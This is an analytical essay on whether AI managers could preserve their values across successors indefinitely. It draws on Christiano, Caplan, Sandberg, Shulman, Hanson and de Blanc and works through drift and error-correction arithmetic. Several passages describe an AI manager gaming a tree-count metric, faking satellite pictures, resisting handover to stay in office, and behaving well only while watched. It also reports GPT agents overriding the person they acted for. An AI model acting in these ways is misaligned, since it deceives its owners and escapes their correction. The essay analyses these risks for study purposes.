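# Can an AI manager hand its values on to its successors and so persist indefinitely?

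## The proposal and the human problem it answers

The succession of managers is the problem of keeping resources in the service of one set of values after the people who hold those values have died. It arises for family fortunes, charitable endowments, companies and states. An owner (the person or body whose values the resources should serve) cannot make every decision forever, and so relies on a manager, meaning whoever decides what happens to the resources. Values are the ultimate aims of those decisions, as distinct from the beliefs and skills used to make them. Two trustees who both want to end malaria share that value even if they disagree about whether to fund bed nets or vaccines.

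Managers also die, retire or leave. A successor replaces the outgoing manager, the predecessor, and never wants quite the same things. The owner can lose in the end even if no single handover goes badly. Suppose a landowner leaves a fortune to protect a forest. The first manager cares about the forest and a little about jobs in the nearby villages. She picks a successor who weighs the two equally, and he picks someone who thinks of the forest mainly as a source of jobs. Both chose in good faith someone with an outlook close to their own, but the third manager spends the money on a sawmill. This is value drift, a change in a manager's values that the original manager or owner would not have endorsed.

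Machines might escape the problem because a machine, unlike a human trustee, can hand over to a copy of itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), suggested this in a May 2014 blog post about wealth.

### Christiano's argument

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, asked whether AI would change that. He starts from a deliberately naive model, in which any set of values keeps its share of the world's resources as long as its holders keep reinvesting, and then goes through how the real world differs from it.

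Christiano treats people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values", and says that certain values control a resource when it is being used to serve them. A politician's self-interest counts as a value in this sense, alongside any ideals the politician has, though Christiano suspects that the ideals may have less influence. On this definition, a succession has to preserve the manager's values rather than the manager. The owner loses nothing if a manager dies and the replacement has the same mixture of values, but control passes to different values if a living manager comes to want something else, even if legal ownership stays the same.

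Christiano gives four reasons why holding resources today does not secure them tomorrow:

1. If 1% of people hold certain values now, nothing guarantees that 1% of the next generation will, because each generation has only a loose and unpredictable influence on what its successors want.
2. Most of the world's income goes to wages, so someone with 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world output.
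3. Governments tax or confiscate the returns on capital and spread them more equally.
4. Owners die and must leave their resources to managers who do not precisely share their values, so with each generation slightly different values take control.

He attributes most of this to the fact that people are the most important resource in the world and nobody can control the people of the next generation.

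His answer to the mortality of owners is that, where a machine can perfectly replace a human manager, it may be possible to design one that exactly shares its predecessor's values. Once technology is stable enough, he adds, the same manager, or copies of it, "may persist indefinitely without significant disadvantage".

Those two sentences make separate claims, and either could be false without the other. The design claim concerns replacing a manager with a successor that has a different architecture or different training. Nobody can simply copy the old values into such a successor; someone has to instill them. Christiano is optimistic because people barely understand human biology, a technology inherited from evolution, but will understand much better the technologies they develop themselves. That was a reasonable expectation in 2014, but it had not come true of AI by 2023. *AGI and Lock-in*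 (2023), a long analysis of whether artificial general intelligence could make institutions stable for millions of years, concedes that humanity knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling humans. It still expects that enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution, but this, like Christiano's expectation, is a forecast about future understanding.

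The continuation claim doesn't require a new design, because an exact copy, with the same program and the same stored parameters (the numbers that training sets), has the same values as the original, whatever they are and whether or not anyone understands them. The claim does require stable technology, a state in which new designs no longer outperform old ones by enough to matter. Before that point, an owner who keeps the old manager falls behind owners who upgrade.

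So the continuation claim could hold even if the design claim failed. The trouble is that the values that persisted would be those of whichever manager was in office when technology settled down, after any number of imperfect handovers.

Christiano is tentative about these claims. He says that owners or predecessors can "probably, eventually" determine the values of machines directly, and he calls his own analysis very simple. His broad conclusion is that machine intelligence may crystallise the distribution of influence, which he considers "plausible though very far from certain". He does not claim that such a world would be good. He worries that the transition could shift a large share of influence to machines with alien values, in which case the lasting values would be ones no human owner had chosen.

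### How small errors compound

Write *f* for handover fidelity, the probability that a successor has the values that its owner or predecessor intended. If every handover succeeds with probability *f*, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, then the probability that *n* handovers all succeed is

$$P(n) = f^n.$$

With a fidelity of 0.9 per handover, the original values have a 35% chance of remaining in place after ten handovers. Raising the fidelity to 0.99 gives them a 37% chance after a hundred.

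| Fidelity per handover | Intact after 10 | Intact after 100 | Intact after 1,000 | Handovers until the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

If human managers serve for 25 years each, a thousand years takes 40 handovers, and an even chance of getting through all of them requires a fidelity of 98.3% per handover. A machine manager replaced by a new design every year would go through a thousand handovers in that time and would need 99.93%. Machines therefore need higher fidelity than people when technical progress is fast, at least until that progress stops.

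"Indefinitely" is a harder word than it looks. For any fixed *f* below 1, the chance of an unbroken chain goes to zero as the handovers pile up. There are two ways round this. One is to stop having risky handovers, which is what stable technology and exact copying would achieve. The other is for fidelity to keep improving, and to do so fast enough. If the *i*-th handover fails with probability ε_i (and none is certain to fail), the chance that the chain never breaks is

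$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-\varepsilon_i),$$

which is above zero only if the failure probabilities add up to a finite total. Let the first handover carry a 10% risk and let the risk halve each time: the total is 20%, and the chain survives forever with a probability of about 81%. Now let the risk fall more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the handover (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). The total grows without limit and the chain is certain to break eventually, although it takes its time about it, with a 47% chance of being intact after a thousand handovers.

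All the figures in the table assume that failures are independent and that nobody ever repairs one, and neither assumption is safe. Failures are not independent if every handover uses the same method and nobody knows how reliable that method is. Suppose there is an even chance that it never fails and an even chance that it works only 80% of the time. The average fidelity for a single handover is still 0.9, but the probability that ten in a row succeed rises from 35% to 55%. Most of that 55% comes from the possibility that the method never fails.

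Repair makes a bigger difference. If an inspector catches and corrects nine out of ten faulty successors before they take over, fidelity rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance that the values survive ten handovers rises from 35% to 90%. The repair has to happen before the handover, because afterwards a successor with the wrong values controls the resources needed to correct it.

The formula also treats a successor's values as either right or wrong, while Christiano worried about values that are *slightly* different each time. Those small changes are better modeled as steps in a walk. If each handover moves the manager's values one step in a random direction, a hundred handovers leave them about ten steps from the start, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If something pushes every step the same way, they end up a hundred steps away. Which case better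 describes human succession depends on why human successors differ from their predecessors.

### The human record

Dictators are an instructive case because they have unusual power over who rises around them, and some have plainly wanted their project to outlast them. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession defeats them. In extracts from a book chapter on totalitarianism, posted at Econlib in 2005, he asked whether such regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. But the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". The chapter came out in 2008, and *AGI and Lock-in* reports it as arguing that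 succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

Caplan adds a reason why a ruler cannot just train a faithful heir. A totalitarian state with freer and richer rivals has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn there demoralises them and changes what they want for their country. This is why Caplan wrote that, as far as technology goes, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He was not writing about AI in those extracts, but a manager that could copy itself would fit the description rather well.

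A reader's comment in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* offers another mechanism. Founding dictators remove everyone ruthless enough to challenge them, so nobody as brutal is left when they die, and the successor is bound to be more moderate. The same reader suggests that North Korea escaped this by keeping power in one family, but another reader doubts that family succession selects for effective brutality. This is conjecture from a discussion thread. If it is right, dictatorships are a bad case of the walk, with early steps that all go the same way, because rulers remove the candidates most like themselves.

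Joseph Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that the power struggles after Stalin and Mao were less a competition between visions of the future than a settling of scores. This differs from the usual account, in which reformers beat conservatives or radicals. Caplan's point still holds, since policy changed a great deal after both deaths. But if the contenders mostly weren't fighting about values, then the winning values prevailed more or less as a by-product, and the change looks more like a random step than a push in a particular direction.

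Two deaths are too few to estimate *f*, and evidence from more dictators makes succession look less decisive. *When Dictators Die* (2016) counted eleven of the world's 55 dictators as aged 69 or older and in declining health, and predicted that their autocratic systems would probably survive their deaths. This is evidence about regimes, and a regime can outlive its leader's values. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin died, but used that power in noticeably different ways. An owner who cares how the resources are used would therefore gain little from an institution that survives only in name.

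Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the most direct challenge to Caplan. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report that Caplan put an 80% chance on Stalin still ruling Russia today if his programme to make himself immortal had worked. Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. This is a standard statistical method for estimating how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of an event, here losing power, at any given moment. He then used the model to simulate a world in which authoritarian leaders do not age. Their average time in power rose by four years, from around twelve.

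This is because dictators usually lose power for reasons other than old age. A new dictator's risk of losing power is high at first because he has many enemies. It drops as he gets rid of his competitors, stays low for a while, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is ageing. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the people around them. If the risk were the same every year, an average tenure of twelve years would mean roughly an 8.3% chance of losing power each year, and an average of sixteen years would mean 6.3%. If ageing explains the difference, it accounts for about a quarter of the risk.

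Sandberg gave the four-year figure in conversation, and in 2023 *AGI and Lock-in* still listed the published results as forthcoming. An average can also hide the cases that matter most for persistence. If 98 dictators out of 100 gained nothing from not ageing and the other two gained two hundred years each, the average gain would be four years. Nobody has observed an unageing dictator, so the data provide little evidence about whether such extreme cases would occur. Past data may also understate the role of age. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. One explanation he considers is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal. If they have, old age will end more of their careers than it used to.

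Caplan and Sandberg disagree about Stalin, but they disagree less on the general question than it seems. Sandberg measures how long one person keeps the job, while Caplan considers what happens to a regime's aims once somebody else takes over, whether after a coup or a death. Together, their points are discouraging for human managers. With an average tenure of twelve years, a century contains about eight handovers; without ageing it contains about six. At a fidelity of 0.9 per handover, ending ageing would raise the chance of the original values lasting the century only from 43% to 53%, which leaves most of the problem unsolved.

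*AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI systems would not have to age or die, and that copies in many places would protect them from accident and assassination. But it lists ageing as only one of several things that have made states unstable, along with foreign intervention, rebellion from within, and new technologies that favour new values. It suggests that a ruler could prevent a palace coup by replacing human supporters with AI systems that share the institution's goals. That works only if someone can give those systems the right goals, so the design claim has to hold for every subordinate as well as for the manager at the top.

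### What a machine manager would have to get right

*AGI and Lock-in* divides the job into storing the values, building AI systems that act on them, and keeping those systems from drifting. It presents storage as solid and the other two parts as less certain. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it also offers no argument that rules out every source of drift. Christiano's proposal needs a somewhat finer division because its managers replace one another over time. Most of the steps affect *f*, and the decision about when to replace a manager sets *n*.

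1. Someone has to say what the manager's values are, precisely enough to tell whether a second manager shares them.
2. The program and the stored parameters have to come through storage and copying undamaged, over and over.
3. A working manager has to keep learning about a changing world without coming to want something else. Failing that, the owner has to reset it from time to time, which means restoring an earlier saved state and losing what the manager has learned since.
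4. When a new design takes over, someone has to get the old values into a system that cannot simply receive a copy of them.
5. A manager that builds its own successor has to pass on the values its owner intended, even if its own have come to differ from them.
6. Someone has to check the successor before it takes control, while a mistake is still cheap to correct.
7. The owner or the manager has to judge when a better design is worth the risk of another handover.

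## What it means for two managers to share values

Estimating handover fidelity requires a way to tell whether a particular successor has the right values. That takes a record of what the old manager valued and a standard for comparing the new manager with it. The landowner's forest fund can serve as a test case for both.

### Ways of recording values

The most exact record is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. A manager with the utility function *U* chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

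$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where *P(s | a)* is the manager's own estimate of the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*. This keeps values (*U*) apart from beliefs (*P*) and makes sameness easy to define: two managers share values if they have the same *U*, give or take a change of scale that never alters a choice. But *U* contains only what its author remembered to put in. If the landowner defines it as the number of hectares under trees, a manager can fell the old oaks, plant two hectares of pine for every hectare lost, and report a record year.

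Drawing on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics, Muehlhauser and a co-author concluded that human values are complex and difficult to specify. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they are impossible to formalise as a utility function, because the mechanisms by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. "Impossible" seems too strong on that argument alone, since a function can take the context as an input. But the function would be very complicated, and if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent those preferences. The argument is also about evolved values. An engineer who built a machine around an explicit utility function could write down its values exactly, but they might not be the owner's.

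A written specification, such as a trust deed or a constitution, doesn't include its author's opinion on cases the author didn't foresee, so readers have to fill those gaps with their own good sense. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Bible, whose authors did not write down enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise. The landowner's deed may be just as little help to a manager deciding whether to replace dying ash trees with genetically engineered ones.

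A stored mind could answer that question. It might be a whole-brain emulation, meaning a software model of a particular person's brain that responds as the person would, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing edge cases with the owner. This kind of record loses the least detail, but nobody can read the values directly from the file; one can only infer them from the mind's answers to questions. It also keeps too much, because an emulation of the landowner would have his vanity and his grudge against his nephew along with his love of the forest. And before it can judge a case about engineered trees, it has to learn some genetics, which changes the mind that was supposed to stay fixed.

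### Standards of sameness

The strictest standard requires two managers to run identical programs with identical stored parameters. Anyone can check this by comparing their files, without understanding them. Exact copies meet the standard when they first start work, but a copy fails it once it has learned anything. A successor with a new design always fails it, however faithfully it keeps the original's values.

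Under a looser standard, two managers share values over a stated range of cases if they make the same choice in every case, given the same options and information. A manager with a new design can meet this standard. The information must be the same because choices depend on beliefs as well as values, so two managers who differ in both can still choose alike.

Suppose that spraying the trees against beetles is worth 15 points to each of two managers but might poison a stream. The first manager puts the chance of poisoning at 10% and counts a poisoned stream as a loss of 100. The second puts the chance at 20% and the loss at 50. Both expect to lose 10 and gain 15, so both spray. Then both learn from a survey that the chance is 25%. The first manager, who cares more about the stream, now expects to lose 25 and stops spraying, while the second expects to lose 12.5 and continues. Their values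 differed from the start, but before the survey their different beliefs happened to offset that difference and led them to the same choice.

A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage offers a way to separate an agent's values from its beliefs. As *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises it, an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, and its choices determine both its utility function and its beliefs. But this requires knowing the agent's preferences among all possible gambles, which is far more than any tester will see. A utility function that fits an agent's choices also need not describe what the agent cares about. The same paper points out that one may be able to assign a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random (a function that scores every outcome equally would fit). A fitted function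 therefore summarises the choices that went into it and is a poor guide to different kinds of cases. For example, a manager that cares about the forest and one that cares about the owner's approval will choose alike while the owner is watching, so a function fitted to those choices may not predict what either will do unobserved.

Another test is whether the old manager, after examining the new one and hearing its reasons, judges that it serves the same values. A successor can pass even if it would have chosen differently because it knows more, which is often the reason for replacing a manager. The test can also allow some other disagreements. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to decide every edge case as its creators would, provided that it stops all the egregious uses and rarely interferes with ordinary life.

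However, small differences add up, as they did in the line of forest managers that ended in a sawmill. If every manager accepts any successor within five units of its own values, ten handovers can move the values fifty units without a rejection. Endorsement therefore protects the owner only if the original manager, or a faithful record of it, still judges the new successor at the hundredth handover, instead of the ninety-ninth successor doing so.

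A successor could also serve the values without holding them, by aiming to do whatever a central stored mind would decide. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, speculatively, that an institution with very complex values would prefer this arrangement. An inspector would then check whether the successor predicts the stored mind's verdicts accurately, by comparing its predictions with the actual verdicts, and whether it is motivated to act on them. Such a successor also has a reason to consult the stored mind when it meets something unfamiliar. The disadvantage is that an error in the stored mind would affect every successor that follows it.

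Whichever standard the owner picks, the definition of fidelity should include the range of cases and how much disagreement is allowed. An *f* of 0.99 means a 99% chance of getting a successor that agrees with its predecessor in all of those cases, not a successor that agrees in 99% of them.

### Why perfect copies can be rivals

Identical programs can have conflicting goals. Suppose the fund runs two copies of one manager, North and South, each with a budget of 50 million and the goal "my own budget should grow". Either copy can spend 2 million to persuade the owner to transfer 10 million to it from the other. If both do this, the transfers cancel out and each is left with 48 million.

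| | South leaves North alone | South lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| North leaves South alone | North 50, South 50 | North 40, South 58 |
| North lobbies | North 58, South 40 | North 48, South 48 |

Each copy does better by lobbying, whatever the other does, so both lobby and the owner loses 4 million. Two copies in exactly the same position might realise that they are bound to decide alike, and that 50 million each is better than 48 million each. But they would have less reason to count on deciding alike once their experiences had made them different.

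The copies conflict because "my" refers to a different budget depending on which copy has the goal. Philosophers call such a goal agent-relative. If the goal is reworded as "the combined budget of North and South should grow", the conflict disappears. The total is 100 if neither copy lobbies, 98 if one does and 96 if both do, so neither has any reason to start. "North's budget should grow" would also work, because South would then help North. Both wordings work because they refer to the same thing whoever holds the goal. For the landowner, the best wording is about the forest and doesn't mention a budget.

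The agent-relative goal that matters most for succession is to stay in office oneself. A manager with that goal has a reason to resist a handover even to a perfect copy of itself.

Emulations of human brains would have this problem, since people want their own happiness and not just happiness in general. Carl Shulman thought that copies could overcome it. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Each member would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change its values, and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state.

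Shulman's argument for why such groups might form starts from selfishness. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves, creates the copies B and C, and cares about them equally. Her preferences are probably best satisfied if B and C care equally about each other. The fund example supports this. If A wants a large combined budget, she gets 96 million with selfish copies and 100 million with copies that share her concern. So a manager with agent-relative values has a reason not to pass those values on to its successors, at least where it can choose what they want.

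A broad view of personal identity might have the same effect as a rewording. An emulation that regards any sufficiently similar mind as itself can be completely selfish without harming its copies. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. He concedes that the survey asked about a copy that replaces the original, not about two copies running at the same time, which is the situation that creates the rivalry.

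The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), took Shulman to picture a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could use at no extra cost. He doubted that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. When parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Even managers with the same values may fail to coordinate. North and South may both want to save the forest, for example, but each assume that the other is watching for fires. Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more cheaply, especially since copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they were created.

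That is a good answer to how copies can avoid fighting, but it is much less help to an owner who wants particular values to last. A contract can stop North from taking South's money, but the forest still ends up with two law-abiding managers who each care about a budget. For persistence, shared values are the goal rather than an easy way to coordinate. Hanson's doubt about whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind is more damaging, and he returned to it in his reply to Christiano.

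### Goals whose terms disappear

What a goal requires can also change while its wording and everyone's motives stay the same. Suppose the landowner's deed requires the manager to keep every species in the forest alive. If biologists decide that two of its beetles are one species, the manager is allowed to let one of the populations die out. If they decide that one beetle is really two species, the manager has to keep both alive.

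De Blanc (2011) treated the problem formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects in that model. In his example, an agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a model based on quantum physics, the new model may contain no atoms, in which case the goal no longer has a definite meaning.

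Call the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The utility function *U* gives numbers to states of *O*₀ only. De Blanc's remedy is to find a map φ from new states back to old ones and to value each new state by what it translates into:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \varphi, \qquad \varphi: O_1 \to O_0.$$

If the map is uncertain, it gives each new state a set of probabilities over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

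To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The test translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. That result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same test is run starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

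He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program translated the squares like this:

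| New square | Old square it translates into |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) |

The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to everything else, which is surely what the programmer wanted.

The goal carries over well because it refers to a place that the agent can see. If the goal is instead to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map assigns 0.496 to the new third square and 1 to the new fourth, so the agent walks to the fourth. That is correct if the owner meant "next to the right end" but wrong if the owner meant "third from the left". Those were the same place on a corridor of four squares, so nobody had any reason to specify which was meant. The map preserves the structure of the old model, which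 doesn't show what the goal was for.

De Blanc's program also settled on different maps from different random starting points, and he kept the best. Two exact copies that ran it separately and stopped too early could end up with different translations, and therefore different values. To avoid this, they would need to share one map. Translation also loses information. Translating from four squares to five and back returns each of the inner squares to itself with a probability of only about 85%. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) reports a similar problem for robots' plans, where some loss of data is inevitable if the two ontologies overlap but differ in structure.

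De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computing for large ones. He considered avoiding the problem altogether by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the theory changes. He rejected this because owners care about the world outside, such as a landowner's trees, and an agent that values only its inputs may tamper with them, for example by faking satellite pictures of the trees.

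### Telling drift from learning

A stored mind copes better with a new theory than a formula does, because someone can explain the theory and ask what follows. But if the mind then changes its verdict, its values may or may not have changed. Suppose the forest manager has always put out every fire, and then learns that some pines release their seeds only in the heat of a fire. If it now lets small fires burn, it has the same values and better information. If it comes back from a year of talks with the villagers convinced that grazing matters as much as trees, its values have changed. In a system that doesn't store its goals separately from its knowledge, either change is just a difference in the parameters.

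*AGI and Lock-in* lists three reasons to suspect that a manager's values have drifted. The simplest is that the manager contradicts the stated values clearly enough for any sensible listener to recognise. If the deed forbids selling land and the manager wants to sell some, people can see the contradiction without a theory of how the manager's mind works. This test covers only what the owner thought to write down.

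Another is rejection by a less informed version of the same manager. The earlier version reads a limited but faithful summary of what the later one wants or how it reasons, and is confident that the later one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. The verdict depends heavily on the summary. "It lets the forest burn" would horrify the earlier version, while "it lets small fires burn because the pines need them to reproduce" probably wouldn't. But a fuller summary also teaches the earlier version more, until it is no longer less informed and may be open to the same persuasion as the later one.

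The remaining sign is dependence on order. If a manager's conclusion varies with the order in which it heard the arguments, or with anything else that should be irrelevant by its own standards, the arguments alone did not produce it. Three arguments can come in six orders, so an owner could give each order to a different fresh copy of the manager. If four copies decide to sell a tenth of the land and two refuse, the order affected the decision. This may only mean that the original values did not settle the question. If all six agree to sell, the owner has ruled out chance, but the arguments may still have misled every copy in the same way, which comparing the copies would not reveal.

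*AGI and Lock-in* says it is not impossible that institutions which take philosophy seriously would converge on very similar behaviour from a wide range of starting values, but it gives no probability. This could happen if there are moral facts that reflection can discover, or if good reasoning leads agents to cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. Differences would then last only in institutions that refused to pursue certain questions.

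If reflection leads managers to converge, two managers with different original values could end up sharing values without any handover between them. A manager that set out to serve the landowner could also, through reflection, adopt values he never wanted. Testing for order-dependence would not reveal this change, because every order would lead to the same values, even though the earlier version of the manager might reject them. The change counts as drift if the owner wants this forest kept whatever the arguments, but not if he wants the manager to think things through, since he has then endorsed the result in advance. A record of the manager's values is incomplete unless it states which of these the owner wants.

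### Values spread through a large system

All of these tests assume that a manager has values definite enough to compare. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017), Hanson argued that this is harder for large systems. More competent systems, social or technical, tend to be larger and more complex, and in his view they lose a bigger percentage to several problems. Their designs become entrenched because many parts depend on them. Their parts fail to coordinate. They suffer agency costs, which are what an owner loses when those acting for the owner have other aims and know things the owner can't see. They also have more trouble preserving values over time, since "a great many diverse parts end up influencing what such systems do". He suspected Christiano of reasoning only from the idea that future AI is very smart, much as medieval theologians deduced the properties of God from his perfection.

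In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik quotes Christiano's answer from the comments that an AI "avoids agency costs because it was designed by the principal to specification". The principal is the party the agent acts for, here the owner.

This reply about agency costs is sound if two conditions hold. Firms and governments have such costs because people arrive with aims of their own. If the owner can specify a manager's aims completely and the builder meets the specification, the manager has no other aims that could cause a loss. But the reply assumes that both conditions hold, and whether they do is what an owner would most like to know. It also assumes that the owner and the designer are the same party. S. Phelps and R. Ranson (2023), whose abstract a reader posted under Hanson's later essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argue that with language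 models they usually aren't. In their simple shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for. Those models are old and the task was small, but the result shows that training by one party does not automatically remove conflicts with another.

Hanson's case also has gaps. The reply makes a general observation about large systems but gives no measurements. In 2017 he had the percentage lost to agency problems rising with size, but in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) he found it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to activity, which would keep the percentage constant. He added that the economic literature had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. If the 2019 view is right, agency losses are bearable, since a fund that always loses 5% still spends 95% on the forest. Christiano's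 answer about agency does not address entrenchment, however, because software becomes entrenched even when it has no selfish parts.

The two disagree less about values than their exchange suggests. Tomasik quotes Hanson as writing in 2018 that it may be possible to build competitive AIs whose values sit in small, modular, redundantly stored parts, insulated from changes elsewhere. Hanson expected such AIs to drift much less from internal causes, though competition would still change which values had influence. The remaining dispute is whether builders can make a manager like that without making it worse at its job. The human mind, the one general intelligence available for study, seems to keep its values in a tangle of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. This favours Hanson's side, but the human mind is only one example, and nobody designed it.

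Hanson's argument is also a bigger problem for Christiano's design claim than for his other claim. If values are spread over a great many parts, nobody can extract them and install them in a new design. But a copy of the whole system includes all those parts, so it starts with the same values.

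## Storing and copying a manager exactly

A copy of a manager starts with the old values only if the stored numbers arrive unchanged, and a manager that lasts a million years has to be copied repeatedly as its hardware wears out. Digital storage makes exact copying the easiest kind of succession. Copying can still fail, though usually not through the gradual degradation people expect.

### Why a digital copy need not degrade

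Digital files can be copied repeatedly without small errors adding up, because they consist of bits, and a bit is either 0 or 1. Suppose a memory chip represents 1 by a full electric charge and 0 by none. If a charge has leaked to 90% of its proper level, the computer still reads a 1 and writes a full charge into the new copy. A photocopier, by contrast, reproduces every smudge and adds some of its own, so a photocopy of a photocopy is worse than the original. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers, such as bits.

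Larger errors do get through. If the charge leaks below half, the computer reads a 0, and every later copy repeats the mistake. Stored information therefore decays unless something maintains it, as Gács (1986) stressed in work on computing with faulty parts. Maintaining it means finding the wrong bits and working out what they should be.

A program can detect changes in stored data with a checksum, a short number that it calculates from a block of data and stores beside it. If a later calculation gives a different number, the block has changed, and the program can replace it from another copy whose checksum still matches, so one good copy is enough. Without checksums, the program can compare the copies and use the most common value for each bit, which works as long as most of them are right.

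An error-correcting code can repair a damaged copy without a second copy to compare it with. For example, 10,000 bits can be arranged in a square of 100 rows and 100 columns, with an extra bit for each row and column that makes its number of 1s even. If one bit in the square flips, one row and one column will have an odd number of 1s, and the wrong bit is where they cross. Since a bit has only two possible values, flipping it back corrects the error. The extra bits take up 2% more space, and better codes can repair many errors at once.

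### How many copies are enough

In this illustration, a manager occupies one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits), enough for 500 billion 16-bit parameters. Each bit of each copy has an assumed one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year, independently of all the others. The owner repairs the copies once a year by majority vote.

A single copy would pick up about eight million wrong bits in its first year. With an odd number of copies *k*, the vote gets a bit wrong only if more than half the copies have that same bit wrong. If *N* is the number of bits and *p* the yearly error rate, the expected number of wrong bits after each vote is about

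$$N \binom{k}{m} p^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{k+1}{2}.$$

| Copies | Copies that must be wrong together | Wrong bits per year | Wrong bits in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 24 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00008 | 80 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years is about one in a billion. If each year counts as a handover, the fidelity *f* is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, far better than the 99.93% needed if a new design took over every year.

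The conclusion holds even if the true error rate is ten times higher than assumed. Nine copies would then produce 100,000 times as many wrong bits, but the chance of even one over the million years would still be only one in 10,000. Skipping the repairs does far more harm. If five copies were left alone for a thousand years, most of them would be wrong on about 80,000 bits, while yearly repair would reduce the expected number to 0.08.

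Error-correcting codes can do the same job with much less storage. The noisy channel theorem, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, implies that for a long enough file, a fixed proportion of extra space can make the chance of error as small as we like. At one error per million bits, the theoretical minimum is about 0.002%, or 21 megabytes for the terabyte. Practical codes need more than this. A fire could still destroy a single coded copy, so a careful owner would keep several copies and use a code in each.

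The effect of one wrong bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the least significant bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it to 0.504. Flipping the most significant bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably wreck the manager's output, though such damage is easy to notice.

### Computing reliably with unreliable parts

The program that counts the votes and the manager also run on hardware that makes mistakes. Ordinary hardware is reliable enough that engineers rarely correct errors in computation, but over a long enough job even rare faults add up.

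*AGI and Lock-in* describes the simplest remedy, which is to break the job into steps, run each step several times on different hardware, and pass the most common answer on to the next step. Suppose a single run of a step goes wrong one time in a thousand. With five runs per step, the most common answer is wrong about once in a hundred million steps, so a job of a million steps has a 1% chance of failure. At the same 1% risk, a job can have nearly 300 million steps with seven runs per step, or 80 billion with nine.

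Hardware needs grow this slowly because each extra pair of runs divides the error by a large factor. If *k* runs produce a wrong majority with a probability of about *e*^(−*ck*), where *c* depends on how often one run fails, a job of *w* steps fails with a probability of at most about *w e*^(−*ck*). To hold that at a chosen level δ, the owner needs

$$k = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{w}{\delta}.$$

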